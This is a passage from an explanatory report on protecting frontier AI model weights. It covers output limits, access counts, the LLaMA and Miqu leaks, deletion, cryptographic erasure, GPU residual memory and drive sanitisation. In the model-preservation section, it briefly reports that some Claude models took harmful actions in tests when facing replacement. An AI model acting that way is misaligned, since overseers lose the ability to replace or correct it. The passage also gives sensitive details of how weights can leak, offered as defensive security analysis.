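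**Output limits** let users run any code on the machine that holds the weights, but allow only a small amount of data to leave it. RAND gives several example limits, which differ more than they might seem to. The table applies them to a 2 TB model with an effective size of 200 GB.

| Example limit | Output allowed per year | Share of 2 TB | Time to extract 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB per hour from one server | 3.5 GB | 0.2% | 57 years |
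| 1 percent of the weights per year | 20 GB | 1% | 10 years |
| 1 GB per month for each of 50 researchers | 600 GB | 30% | 4 months |

The limit in the last row is thirty times looser than the one above it, but still tight for some kinds of research. An interpretability researcher who exported complete activation records from the largest Llama 3 model, at 4.1 MB per token, would use up a month's allowance after about 240 tokens, less than a page of text. The researcher would have to do the analysis on the protected machine and export only the results.

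RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful for prevention and would hardly restrict legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Based on the activation figures, they may have disagreed because the burden on a team depends on how much of its work can move onto the protected machine. A team that exports short answers would barely notice the limit, but a team whose tools rely on downloading raw data would have to rebuild them.

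On an **isolated network**, engineers work freely with the weights on machines that have no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND considers this promising for the work that needs the most flexibility, but expensive and difficult to scale. The approach relies on people being unable to carry out much data without electronics. Printing the 4-bit version of a trillion-parameter model would take about 330 million pages, at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page.

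All of these interfaces must allow legitimate copies, for example when a company opens a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people approve any such copying, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Each approval would cover a fixed number of copies, which would stay within the same system of controls. A company that followed this rule would have a record of every authorised copy, unlike one that lets researchers copy files freely.

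### How many people should have access

RAND's SL3 benchmark also limits how many people may use the more flexible kinds of access:

| Kind of access | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Running any code, with limited output | 100 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

Some of the experts RAND consulted strongly asserted that a company cannot secure its weights unless it drastically reduces the number of people with authorised access, for example to the low tens. Others said such a reduction was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

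A simple calculation shows why some of them wanted a small number. Suppose that each person with access has an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking the weights, whether by choice, under pressure or because an attacker has taken over their account. The probability of at least one leak among n people is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 2 percent a year for 20 people, 9.5 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000. The 0.1 percent is invented for illustration, but the risk grows with the number of people whatever the true figure is. Insiders are also a risk at companies with good security. Thiergart gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. She says most people regard Google as a leader in security.

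The same formula also supports giving more people access if a company can reduce the risk per person. An employee who can only send prompts and receive text has far fewer ways to leak the weights than one who can copy the file. If a restricted interface reduced each person's yearly chance of leaking the weights from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent, 1,000 people would pose a total risk of about 1 percent a year, half that of 20 people with full access. RAND argues in general terms that better interfaces can significantly ease the trade-off between security and productivity.

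So the disagreement is partly about engineering. If good interfaces can support most research, a company can give many people access to the model while restricting the weights to very few. If a lot of important work needs the raw weights, a limit in the low tens would force researchers to wait for the few colleagues who have access, or to drop some of the work. In 2024 the popular research tools still required full access, which supports the sceptics, but better tools would change that.

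Thiergart said that strict compartmentalisation of the kind used in secret government programmes would reduce productivity at AI companies too much, and that US security clearances take too long for the industry. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, warns that security proposals which ignore such drawbacks will only lead to more inertia. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues puts less weight on a fixed number of people and instead sorts staff into five levels by what they can access, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each level. It also requires two people to authorise critical operations. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

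### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

Both leaks that RAND cites involved weights that a developer had given to people outside the company. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. Meta couldn't control what recipients did with the files, and by early March someone had posted them online for anyone to download. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, so a 16-bit copy took up about 130 GB, which fits on a portable drive.

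The second leak began on or about 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Someone also posted a link to it on the message board 4chan. People soon suspected that the model came from the French developer Mistral, partly because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on X, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* (2024). He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said that the leaked file was a quantised, or compressed, version of an old model. Mistral had trained that model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

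The leaked copy was still useful after compression. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* (2024) reported that in most early community tests the copy equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest openly available model. In one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. This testing was informal, and people who test a mysterious new model may be more likely to share impressive results, but the tests suggest that a compressed copy can keep much of a model's value. The model's name indicates 70 billion parameters, so a 4-bit version would take up about 35 GB, compared with 140 GB at 16-bit precision.

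Further derived copies appeared almost immediately. VentureBeat quotes a machine learning scientist who had already found a good unquantised version that another user had made from the leaked files. Converting a quantised model back to a larger format cannot restore the detail lost to rounding, but it makes the model easier to fine-tune. It also changes the file's hash, so a hash search for the file Mistral had given its customer would not have found the converted copy.

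Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify where a copy came from. A watermark may help a developer find out which customer leaked a file, and the risk of being identified may deter some people, but a watermark does not stop a leaked file from spreading. The model was still on Hugging Face when VentureBeat published its article, and Mensch had left a comment there suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

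Neither case is strong evidence of how well companies protect their most valuable models, because Meta had chosen to share LLaMA widely with researchers and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its old model "quite openly". But a more valuable model could leak in the same way if its developer gave another organisation a readable copy.

### What outside evaluators receive

Governments and private organisations also test frontier models, often before release. The number of copies this adds depends on the kind of access the developer gives them.

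| Access | What the evaluator can do | New copy outside the developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Send prompts and score the answers | No |
| API with safeguards reduced or removed | Test abilities that the public version refuses to use | No |
| Deeper access through the developer's systems | Read token probabilities or activations, or fine-tune the model | No |
| Weights on the evaluator's own machines | Any test, with any software | Yes |

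A public statement that an evaluator "had access" to a model could refer to any row of the table, so it doesn't show whether a copy of the weights left the company. Most tests of what a model can do don't technically require a copy to leave. An evaluator who wants to study activations or try to remove the model's refusals needs more than an ordinary API, but the developer can run those experiments on its own machines at the evaluator's request or let the evaluator work there through a restricted interface.

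Evaluators have good reasons to want the weights anyway. If all the tests run on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to trust that the model behind the API is the one the developer will release, and that the developer is not watching the tests. Some evaluators, particularly in national security, may also have test questions they do not want a private company to see. With the weights on its own machines, an evaluator can examine the model directly and keep its questions secret.

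RAND's SL3 benchmark allows little of this. Under it, no third-party service should have access to the weights, and sufficiently capable models should have no separate API that bypasses the usual monitoring and limits. A strict reading of the API rule would also complicate the second row of the table, because an evaluator who measures dangerous abilities often needs a version without the usual refusals. A developer could satisfy both aims by removing the refusals for the evaluator while keeping the logging and output limits that protect the weights.

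If an evaluator does receive the weights, their security depends on the evaluator as well as the developer. RAND requires suppliers that can reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer, and the same reasoning applies to a testing organisation. A company that protects a model at SL3 but sends a readable copy to an institute with SL2 security has in effect reduced the model's protection to SL2.

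## Backups, replicas and retained old models

Storage systems prevent data loss by making copies. A developer that puts one finished weights file into ordinary cloud storage may soon have half a dozen copies, most of them made automatically. The developer may also have good reasons never to delete the model.

### How storage systems multiply a file

Redundancy protects a file against broken drives. A system that keeps three full copies of everything needs 6 TB for a 2 TB weights file. A cheaper method, erasure coding, might cut the file into 10 fragments and calculate 4 more, so that any 10 of the 14 are enough to rebuild it. That takes up 2.8 TB. The storage software treats all the copies or fragments as one file, so a delete command applies to all of them. Redundancy is therefore no help when someone deletes a file by mistake, and storage systems offer other features for that:

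- Versioning keeps the old version of a file when somebody overwrites or deletes it.
- A snapshot preserves the state of a whole storage volume at one moment. The system cannot free the space of a deleted file while any snapshot still refers to it.
- Replication between regions copies each new file to a distant data centre, in case a fire or power failure disables the first one.
- Disaster-recovery backups sit in a separate account or on tape, often with a lock that stops even administrators from deleting them before a set date.

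Selling a model through several cloud providers multiplies these copies. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services run models for customers, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe placing models with smaller providers near users or in customers' data centres. Each site needs the weights file and may have its own snapshots and backups. With key release, the host can store the file without being able to read it.

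### What a delete command leaves behind

Suppose a company stores a model in one region, replicates it to a second, and offers it through another cloud provider. The replication passes on new files but not deletions, a common precaution against accidents. On 1 March an engineer deletes the model's weights from the first region.

| Copy | Effect of the command | When the copy disappears |
|---|---|---|
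| File in the main region | Becomes a hidden old version, kept for 30 days | 31 March |
| Nightly snapshots, kept for 35 days | None | Early April |
| Monthly backups, locked for a year | None | 1 February next year, for the latest one |
| Replica in the second region | None | When someone deletes it |
| File at the other cloud provider | None | When someone deletes it |
| Files cached on inference servers | None | When something overwrites them |

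The engineer sees an empty folder, but every copy in the table still exists the next day. After a year, time limits have removed the first three, and the rest remain until somebody remembers to delete them. The settings are meant to keep copies so that unwanted deletions can be undone, but they also keep copies the company wants deleted.

### Uber's backups and Microsoft's storage token

An old backup can expose a lot of data, as happened at Uber. *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, a 2018 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, alleges that Uber kept unencrypted database backups in Amazon's cloud storage. Until about September 2014, Uber let all its engineers and programs use a single access key with full control over that storage. An engineer posted the key publicly on GitHub, and in May 2014 an intruder used it to read a file containing more than 100,000 drivers' names and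 licence numbers. Uber did not notice until September.

In 2016 intruders entered Uber's private code repository, found an access key in plain text, and used it to download 16 files over about a month. The files contained about 25.6 million names and email addresses. Nearly all the exposed information came from unencrypted backups and was more than a year old. Uber found out when one of the attackers demanded a six-figure payment. The FTC then proposed a broader settlement that would require Uber to address access keys and cloud storage in its privacy programme.

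Encrypting the backups would not have stopped the intruders if the access key also let them request decryption. Many cloud services automatically decrypt a file for anyone with permission to read it.

A Microsoft AI researcher shared some open-source image-recognition models through a link containing a SAS token, a signed web address that grants access to files in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the link, describes it in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The token gave access to the entire storage account and let its holder read, overwrite and delete files. It had been on GitHub since July 2020. In October 2021, a day after the token expired, someone extended it to 2051. Microsoft revoked it in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

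Microsoft (2023) said the account held backups of two former employees' workstations but no customer data. Wiz found passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages in the backups. Microsoft's scans had already detected the link, but the company had wrongly marked it as a false alarm.

Model weights could escape in the same way. A workstation backup copies whatever is on the machine, so a weights file that a researcher keeps on a laptop for a day may remain in the backup after the researcher leaves the company. A company can also know about every copy of a file without knowing who can read it. Listing storage accounts would not have revealed the exposure that Wiz describes. The account looked private on inspection, and Azure had no record of the token because the user's own browser creates such tokens.

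### Why developers keep old models

Developers also keep old weights on purpose. If a new model has problems after release, switching back to the previous one is the quickest fix. Researchers want old models so they can compare them with new ones or repeat experiments published years ago.

The law can also forbid deletion. A company that expects a lawsuit may have to preserve relevant evidence, which could include a model trained on disputed data. The July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, US government guidance on erasing data, notes that federal agencies may destroy official records only under procedures set by law (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025).

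Anthropic has publicly promised to keep its models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers the weights of all publicly released models and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward". The company will preserve them "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It lists four drawbacks of retiring models:

- In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.
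- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers still have a lot to learn from past models.
- Most speculatively, models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects.

Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights lets it bring a model back later. Anthropic calls this a "small and low-cost first step", which is plausible because a single large hard drive can hold several 2 TB models. Offering a model to the public costs much more, and that cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. A retired model can therefore be stored for years as an encrypted file that no server needs to open. The commitment does not specify how many copies Anthropic will keep, where it will store them or how it will protect them. It also does not cover training checkpoints or test versions that never had significant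 use.

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this policy, on 5 January 2026, though the company did not shut Opus 3 down entirely. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the model was an exception because of its popularity, and that Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models.

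It is unclear how many other developers have such a policy. The AI commentator Zvi (2025) wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen elsewhere, but this is one observer's impression. Developers that publish their weights have less need for such a policy, since anyone can keep a copy.

Zvi also discusses the objection that the promise lasts only as long as the company does. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if releasing them would still be unsafe. Without such a plan, a bankrupt developer's models and any unlisted backups might pass to whoever bought its assets.

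### How cryptographic erasure works

A developer that does want to delete a model may not have to find every copy. Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. For a weights file, it could work like this:

1. Before storing the weights, a program generates a random data key and encrypts the file with it.
2. A key management service encrypts the data key with a second key, called a wrapping key. The program stores the encrypted data key next to the file.
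3. The storage system makes its usual replicas, snapshots and backups, all of them encrypted.
4. To erase the model, the developer destroys the wrapping key and any unencrypted copies of the data key.
5. Every encrypted copy of the file becomes useless at once, including those that the developer has forgotten.

Each model needs its own wrapping key, or step 4 would erase other models too. If the second region or the other cloud provider uses different keys, the developer has to destroy those as well.

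Chandramouli and Hibbard write that destroying the key typically takes a fraction of a second. It may be the only option for cloud storage, where customers cannot reach the physical drives. The final version, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), came out in September from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It adds guidance on destroying keys and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable. The draft sets conditions for using the method, and a developer could easily fail them:

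| Condition | How a developer could fail it |
|---|---|
| Encryption came before storage | The cluster saved plaintext checkpoints, and the company turned on encryption later |
| No copy of the key remains | A backup of the key server still contains one |
| No plaintext exists elsewhere | An engineer decrypted the weights to investigate a fault and saved the result |

If the company in the earlier example had met these conditions, destroying the keys on 1 March would have immediately made the copies in the first five rows of that table unreadable. The cached files on the inference servers would have remained readable if the servers had saved them after decryption.

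The draft also assumes that an organisation can correctly identify where its information is. It calls this a critical first step but leaves it out of scope, and warns that an organisation that skips it will probably lose control of some sensitive data. Cryptographic erasure can therefore make forgotten encrypted copies unreadable, but it has no effect on forgotten plaintext copies.

According to BitRaser, a seller of data-erasure software, the final guidance requires organisations to document each erasure, including how they handled the keys. Such a record can be good evidence that someone destroyed a key, but it is much weaker evidence that no other copy of the key existed.

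### Key escrow and irrecoverable keys

Losing a common 256-bit (32-byte) key can mean losing a model that was very expensive to train, so companies back up their keys. Some use key escrow, in which another department or an outside firm holds a copy, and many have an emergency procedure for reaching the data when the usual system or staff are unavailable. These arrangements make cryptographic erasure less certain. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on it for devices with backed-up or escrowed data or keys unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where it kept the keys.

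Secret sharing is a partial solution. It divides a key into, say, five shares, any three of which can reconstruct it, while two reveal nothing. Suppose that each copy or share has an independent 5 percent chance of being lost and a 5 percent chance of being stolen:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 5% |
| Five full copies | 0.00003% | 23% |
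| Five shares, any three needed | 0.1% | 0.1% |

On both counts, splitting the key into shares is much better than keeping a single copy. To erase the key, the company has to destroy at least three of the five shares and any complete copy that someone made when using the key.

RAND goes further at SL5, where it calls for an "irrecoverable key policy" that rules out alternative access and key retrieval systems. Under this policy, nobody can recover a lost key, including the company's executives and anyone who has bribed or threatened them. This fits RAND's general rule for SL5 that security takes strong priority over availability.

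Such a policy is hard to combine with a promise to preserve a model for as long as the company exists. The company could keep several encrypted copies in different places, each with its own key inside hardware that never reveals it. A hardware failure would then destroy only one copy. However, the company would have more copies to guard, and would have to destroy all of their keys to erase the model.

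### Why stolen ciphertext still matters

A thief who copies an encrypted weights file (the ciphertext) can't run the model, but can keep the file and wait for the key. The thief then needs only a 32-byte key rather than 2 TB of weights, so the model's size no longer offers any protection. Even the tightest output limit among RAND's examples, 400 KB per hour, would let out 12,500 keys an hour. The ciphertext and the key can also leak years apart, through different people, and each leak may look minor at the time.

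If the encryption is sound, guessing the key is impractical, since trying every 128-bit key at a billion billion guesses per second would take about 11 trillion years. The danger is a flaw in the cipher, in the program that uses it, or in how the system protects the key. A large quantum computer would reduce a good 256-bit cipher to roughly 128-bit strength, which is still enough, but it would break the older public-key methods that many systems use to send or wrap keys. Someone who had recorded both the encrypted weights and the exchange that delivered the key could then decrypt the weights.

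Weights probably lose value faster than many other secrets, because newer models overtake old ones. A competitor might have little use for a ten-year-old model, although any dangerous knowledge in it could still help an attacker.

A developer that discovers such a theft can make the stolen file useless by destroying every copy of the key that decrypts it, including those in backups and escrow, provided the thief doesn't already have a copy of the key. Re-encrypting the developer's own files with a new key doesn't help, because the old key still decrypts the stolen file.

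## Weight data left in GPU memory, storage and retired hardware

Deleting a file or closing a program usually leaves the data in place. The computer marks the space as free and, to save time, overwrites it only when the space is needed for something else. Until then, someone can still recover the old contents, which are called residual data. Destroying the encryption key makes encrypted residual data unreadable, but a machine has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so the residual data on that machine may well be plaintext.

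How long leftover weight data lasts depends on the hardware. Memory, including GPU memory, loses its contents soon after the power goes off, while disks and solid-state drives keep theirs for years. Data left in memory is therefore mainly a risk while several programs or customers share a running machine, but data left on drives is still a risk after the machine has left the building.

### The LeftoverLocals disclosure

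A GPU stores model weights in its large main memory. Each group of processing cores also has a much smaller local memory, which holds the numbers a program is working on. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a disclosure by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a flaw that let one program read data another had left in local memory.

The researchers tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the flaw in GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google told them that the flaw also affected some Imagination GPUs. Nvidia and Arm confirmed that their products were not affected, and the tests did not find the flaw in Intel's GPUs. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), the paper version of the disclosure, notes that earlier researchers had found similar leaks in Nvidia's GPUs, even between virtual machines. Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that this is why Nvidia's GPUs had no such leak by 2023. Nvidia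 dominates the market for AI hardware, so the flaw probably did not affect most of the GPUs that hold frontier weights.

The researchers demonstrated the leak on a large AMD graphics card running an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each call to the GPU leaked about 5.5 MB, roughly the card's entire local memory, and one query to the model leaked about 181 MB. They used this data to reconstruct the model's responses to another user with high accuracy.

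About 80 MB of the data leaked per query were weights, enough to identify which public model the other user was running but not to copy it. Anyone can download a public model in full. A 7-billion-parameter model at 5 bits per weight takes up about 4.4 GB, so 80 MB is less than 2 percent of it. Repeating the query would not necessarily reveal the rest, because the leaked data is whatever the calculation loaded last. If the weights had been secret, an attacker would have obtained only a small sample of them, with no public copy to compare it with.

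The attacking program also had to run on the same GPU as the victim's. Trail of Bits thought the big cloud providers were unlikely to share GPUs this way, though it had no conclusive evidence. The problem may be more likely on a developer's own research machines, if staff run untested code on a GPU that a colleague has just used for a model.

Imagination released a fix in December 2023. By January 2024, Apple had fixed its newest chips but apparently not the M2 MacBook Air, and Qualcomm had patched some devices. AMD began releasing fixes in May 2024. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops programs from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers (small stores inside the processing cores) between them. An administrator has to turn the mode on, because it slows down GPUs that several programs share. On the MI210, a data-centre card, the fix that separates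 virtual machines requires a firmware update from June 2025. Two servers with identical AMD cards can therefore leave different data behind, and they can only be told apart by checking their settings.

### When GPUs clear their memory

Several later findings also concern AMD. Anyone can inspect much of AMD's software, and the company publishes flaws it finds itself, so the number of findings doesn't show that its GPUs are the least secure.

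| Disclosed | Where the data remained | Who could read them | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Registers | Another program on the GPU | Clearing mode, off by default |
| February 2025 | Main memory, through Linux graphics drivers | Another program on the GPU | Linux 6.10 and later drivers |
| May 2026 | Shared registers on three data-centre cards, among others | An administrator of another virtual machine | Driver from June 2025 |
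| 2026 | Newly allocated main memory, through the Linux compute driver | The program that received the memory | Clearing at allocation |

The first finding, in AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, involved leftover pixels, which have little to do with weights. The second matters more in principle because main memory holds the weights. However, AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* lists the main data-centre cards as unaffected, and AMD did not believe the flaw affected products using ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing. The third did affect data-centre cards, the MI210, MI300X and MI325X. AMD (2026) rated its severity 4.6 out of 10 and released the corrected driver eleven months before it published the flaw.

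The last finding concerns the Linux driver that ROCm relies on. According to the US government's vulnerability database, as reproduced by vuln.today, the driver wiped memory when a program released it but did not clear it again before giving it to the next program, which could therefore see old data. The only leftovers the entry specifies are fragments of page tables, the records of where things are in memory, which crashed jobs running on several GPUs. A driver might clear memory at both moments because wiping on release shortens the time that the data exist, while clearing at allocation catches anything that the first wipe missed or that the system wrote in between.

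Neither kind of clearing removes weights from memory that a program still holds. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how PyTorch, the library that many inference servers are built on, reserves large regions of GPU memory and reuses them, so that it rarely needs to request more from the driver. If an operator unloads a model but leaves the server program running, the weights may stay in that reserved memory until something overwrites them, because the driver doesn't wipe memory that the program hasn't released.

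In ordinary operation, memory from Nvidia's standard allocation function "is not cleared", according to the company's documentation for programmers. This leaves open whether the driver clears memory before giving it to another program. Nvidia says that in confidential computing mode on its H100 GPU, the firmware wipes the GPU's state and memory when the operator turns the mode on, and again when a customer's virtual machine shuts down and the host resets the GPU.

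### Host memory, swap and crash dumps

Weights usually pass through a server's ordinary memory on their way to the GPU, and training snapshots may stay there longer. Linux fills memory with zeros before giving it to a different program, so programs rarely see each other's leftover data directly. But memory released within a program normally keeps its contents until that program reuses it.

In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested whether prompts stay in memory after use. They put a unique random code in each prompt, ran the model on a consumer system, and then searched the server program's memory for the code. It was still there after the answer was complete, because ordinary processing had made several plaintext copies of the prompt. Cleaning the memory removed much of the residue but not all. They assumed the attacker was another program running under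 the same user account, which has less access than an administrator.

The result doesn't transfer directly to weights, because prompts are short texts that software copies at almost every step, while weights arrive in a few huge blocks. It is more worrying for decryption keys, which are also short and may pass through several pieces of software. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that some applications wrote prompts to disk in plaintext, where clearing memory would not remove them.

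The operating system can also write weights to a drive. When memory runs short, it may move rarely used data to an area of the drive called swap. It doesn't need to do this with data it can read again from a file. But if a server has decrypted the weights into ordinary memory, the decrypted copy isn't in any file, so the system may write it to swap. The developer then has plaintext weights on a drive that it believes holds only encrypted ones. Encrypting swap with a temporary key prevents this, as does turning swap off, which many large clusters do anyway for speed.

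Crash dumps may travel further than swap data, because an engineer who can't diagnose a crash may send the dump to the hardware or software vendor with part of the model still in it.

### How long memory chips keep data without power

A computer's main memory, usually DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to refresh it many times a second. The data remains for a short time after the refreshing stops, although people long assumed that it vanished immediately. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman et al., 2008) found that at normal operating temperatures, complete loss took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds, depending on the machine. In chips cooled to about −50 °C, less than 1 percent of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power. In liquid nitrogen, 0.17 percent had changed after an hour.

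The team was trying to recover disk encryption keys, and it managed to reconstruct them despite some errors. Similar errors would do more damage to weights. If 1 percent of bits change at random, about 15 percent of 16-bit weights contain at least one error, and depending on which bit changes, an error can make a weight billions of times too large. A thief could filter out many of the absurd values, but looking for the key to the encrypted weights file would be simpler.

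Those measurements come from machines built between about 1999 and 2007, and the newer ones tended to lose data faster. Later processors also scramble data on the way to memory, but mainly for electrical reasons. In 2017, Yitbarek and colleagues showed that an attacker could undo the scrambling in systems with DDR4, the standard memory of the time. Encryption is a stronger defence. On a server with an encrypted TEE, the key stays inside the processor and is lost when the power is cut, so a cooled memory module contains only ciphertext.

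The high-bandwidth memory on AI accelerators is also a form of DRAM, but manufacturers build it into the same package as the GPU, so a thief can't pull it out and plug it into another computer within a few seconds. Public measurements of how long it keeps data without power are scarce, though the physics suggests seconds or minutes at room temperature. An accelerator that goes back to the manufacturer for repair will almost certainly have lost its weights before the courier collects it, but drives from the same server will still hold any weights stored on them.

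### Why overwriting a solid-state drive can miss data

Overwriting a file on a magnetic hard disk normally replaces the old data in the same physical place. A solid-state drive (SSD) stores data in pages of flash memory, and it can't rewrite a page until it has erased the whole block of pages around it. When a computer overwrites data, the SSD therefore writes the new version to an empty page and updates its internal map. The old version stays where it was, invisible to the computer, until the drive erases that block.

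SSDs also contain more flash than their stated capacity, to allow for this shuffling and for wear. For *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues filled drives with recognisable patterns, tried to erase them, and then took the drives apart and read the chips directly. The drives had between 6 and 25 percent more flash than stated, and one held up to 16 old copies of some files.

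| Method | What remained |
|---|---|
| Deleting a file normally | 4 to 91 percent of the file |
| Overwriting a single file by various published standards | Something in every case, up to 76 percent |
| Overwriting the free space 100 times | 79 to 87 percent of the deleted files |
| Overwriting the whole drive | Usually nothing after two passes, but about 1 percent on one drive after twenty |
| The drive's built-in erase command | Nothing on four of seven drives tested |
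| Demagnetising the chips | Everything |

The built-in command should be the most reliable method, since the manufacturer knows where all the data are. Of the three drives where it failed, two erased their data only under certain conditions and otherwise reported an error. The third reported success but left all its data intact, and the researchers could still open its file system. An eighth drive encrypted everything and claimed to erase itself by deleting the key, but the researchers could not verify this.

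These drives are now fifteen years old, and none of them supported a newer set of erase commands that has since become common, so the percentages aren't a reliable guide to drives sold today. But the design that caused the problem is still in use, and drives now hold far more data. A 15 TB drive with only 6 percent extra flash has about 0.9 TB of space that the computer can't directly access or overwrite, which is nearly enough to hold a complete 1 TB model.

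Wei and colleagues recovered the data without a state laboratory, using a chip reader they built for $1,000. They estimated that a simpler one would cost $200.

### Clear, purge and destroy

The US guidance on media sanitisation by Chandramouli and Hibbard sorts erasure methods by the effort needed to recover the erased data. Cyber Compliance Watch, a website on compliance rules, summarises the three categories in the September 2025 revision as follows.

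| Category | Typical methods | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting the storage that users can reach | Casual recovery |
| Purge | Cryptographic erasure, block erasure | Sophisticated laboratory attacks |
| Destroy | Shredding, incineration | Any recovery, and nobody can use the device again |

Clearing an SSD is a poor choice for model weights because it misses the areas where the 2011 tests found remnants, and the attackers a frontier developer worries about most have laboratories that could recover them. Purging is enough if the drive does it correctly. Destruction doesn't depend on the drive working correctly, but the pieces have to be small enough. A shredder made for hard disks may let a whole flash chip through, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants solid-state storage reduced to particles of 2 mm or less.

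The previous edition, from 2014, gave its own instructions for particular techniques and tools. Except for cryptographic erasure, the new edition refers readers to IEEE 2883 (an industry standard for erasing storage), NSA specifications or a standard that their organisation has approved (NIST, 2025). It also discusses how an organisation can establish trust in a vendor's version of a technique, which matters because a drive can falsely report success, as in the earlier example. The new edition is mainly about running a sanitisation programme across an organisation rather than erasing one device by hand.

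That change of emphasis makes sense for an AI developer. Choosing a good way to sanitize one drive is fairly easy, but making sure that every drive from thousands of servers gets sanitized is harder.

### How much of a model one part holds

A single hardware component may contain anything from a small fragment of a model's weights to several complete copies. The table assumes a 1 TB model, such as one with a trillion parameters at 8-bit precision, running on 16 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

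| Part | Weights it holds | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Local memory of one GPU, at 5.5 MB | 5.5 MB | 0.0006% |
| Main memory of one GPU | 62.5 GB | 6.25% |
| One server with eight GPUs | 500 GB | 50% |
| One of 14 drives in an erasure-coded set, any ten of which are enough | 100 GB | 10% |
| One large drive with the whole file | 1 TB | 100% |

A thief can't run 6.25 percent of a model. If the developer has split every matrix among a server's GPUs, each GPU holds part of many layers but no complete layer. Even the 500 GB from one server may be only the first half of the layers, which turn text into intermediate numbers but don't produce an answer. Someone with enough computing power might train a replacement for the missing half, which would probably cost less than training the whole model. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights could be dangerous in some architectures, but the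 danger also depends on which quarter it is.

Fragments are more useful to a thief who can combine them. Suppose that a developer runs many copies of this model and that parts with readable data leak at random from any of the 16 positions. The thief would need about 11 parts on average to cover half of the positions and 54 to cover all of them. However, companies usually replace whole racks at a time rather than retiring hardware at random. Two complete servers contain all 16 positions, and a single shelf of drives may contain all 14 pieces of the erasure-coded file.

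If stolen drives hold only encrypted data, the thief also needs the key, which might be in a fragment of memory or on a small boot drive. A developer that sorts retired parts by how much model data they could hold would treat the boot drive as harmless, even though it might be the most valuable part in the rack because it holds the key.

### Failed parts and retired equipment

Hardware fails steadily during a large training run, as Meta's hundreds of interruptions in 54 days suggest. A failed drive may no longer respond to an erase command even though its flash chips are still readable. A developer that returns the drive under warranty gives the manufacturer the data, and possibly then a refurbisher. Some server vendors offer contracts that let customers keep failed drives. Without one, a developer has to give up the warranty replacement, trust the vendor, or have encrypted the drive from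 the start.

Working drives may be reused for other work. In a 2026 survey by Blancco, over 30 percent of enterprises reported a data leak in the previous year, and a third of those leaks came from redeployed devices that still held data. Blancco sells erasure software and benefits from alarming figures, so the proportion may be too high.

Two US regulators have documented a larger-scale failure at the bank Morgan Stanley, which closed two data centres belonging to its wealth management business in 2016. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the bank's brokerage arm hired a moving and storage company with no experience of data destruction to decommission thousands of drives and servers. The movers sold devices to another company, and some ended up on an internet auction site with unencrypted customer data still on them. The firm later recovered some of the devices, but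 the SEC found that it had not recovered the vast majority.

A second failure came to light when the firm replaced equipment in its local offices and branches. It could not account for 42 servers, all of which might have held unencrypted customer data. The servers had come with encryption software, but the firm had left it switched off for years.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Morgan Stanley's banks $60 million in 2020. In 2022, the SEC fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm $35 million for failures that affected about 15 million customers. The brokerage arm settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

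The buyers obtained this data from ordinary drives, without needing a chip reader or liquid nitrogen. The firm had trusted a contractor with the drives and hadn't checked what it did with them. An AI developer that rents its servers faces the same problem indirectly, because the cloud provider or data-centre operator decides when a drive leaves and who collects it.

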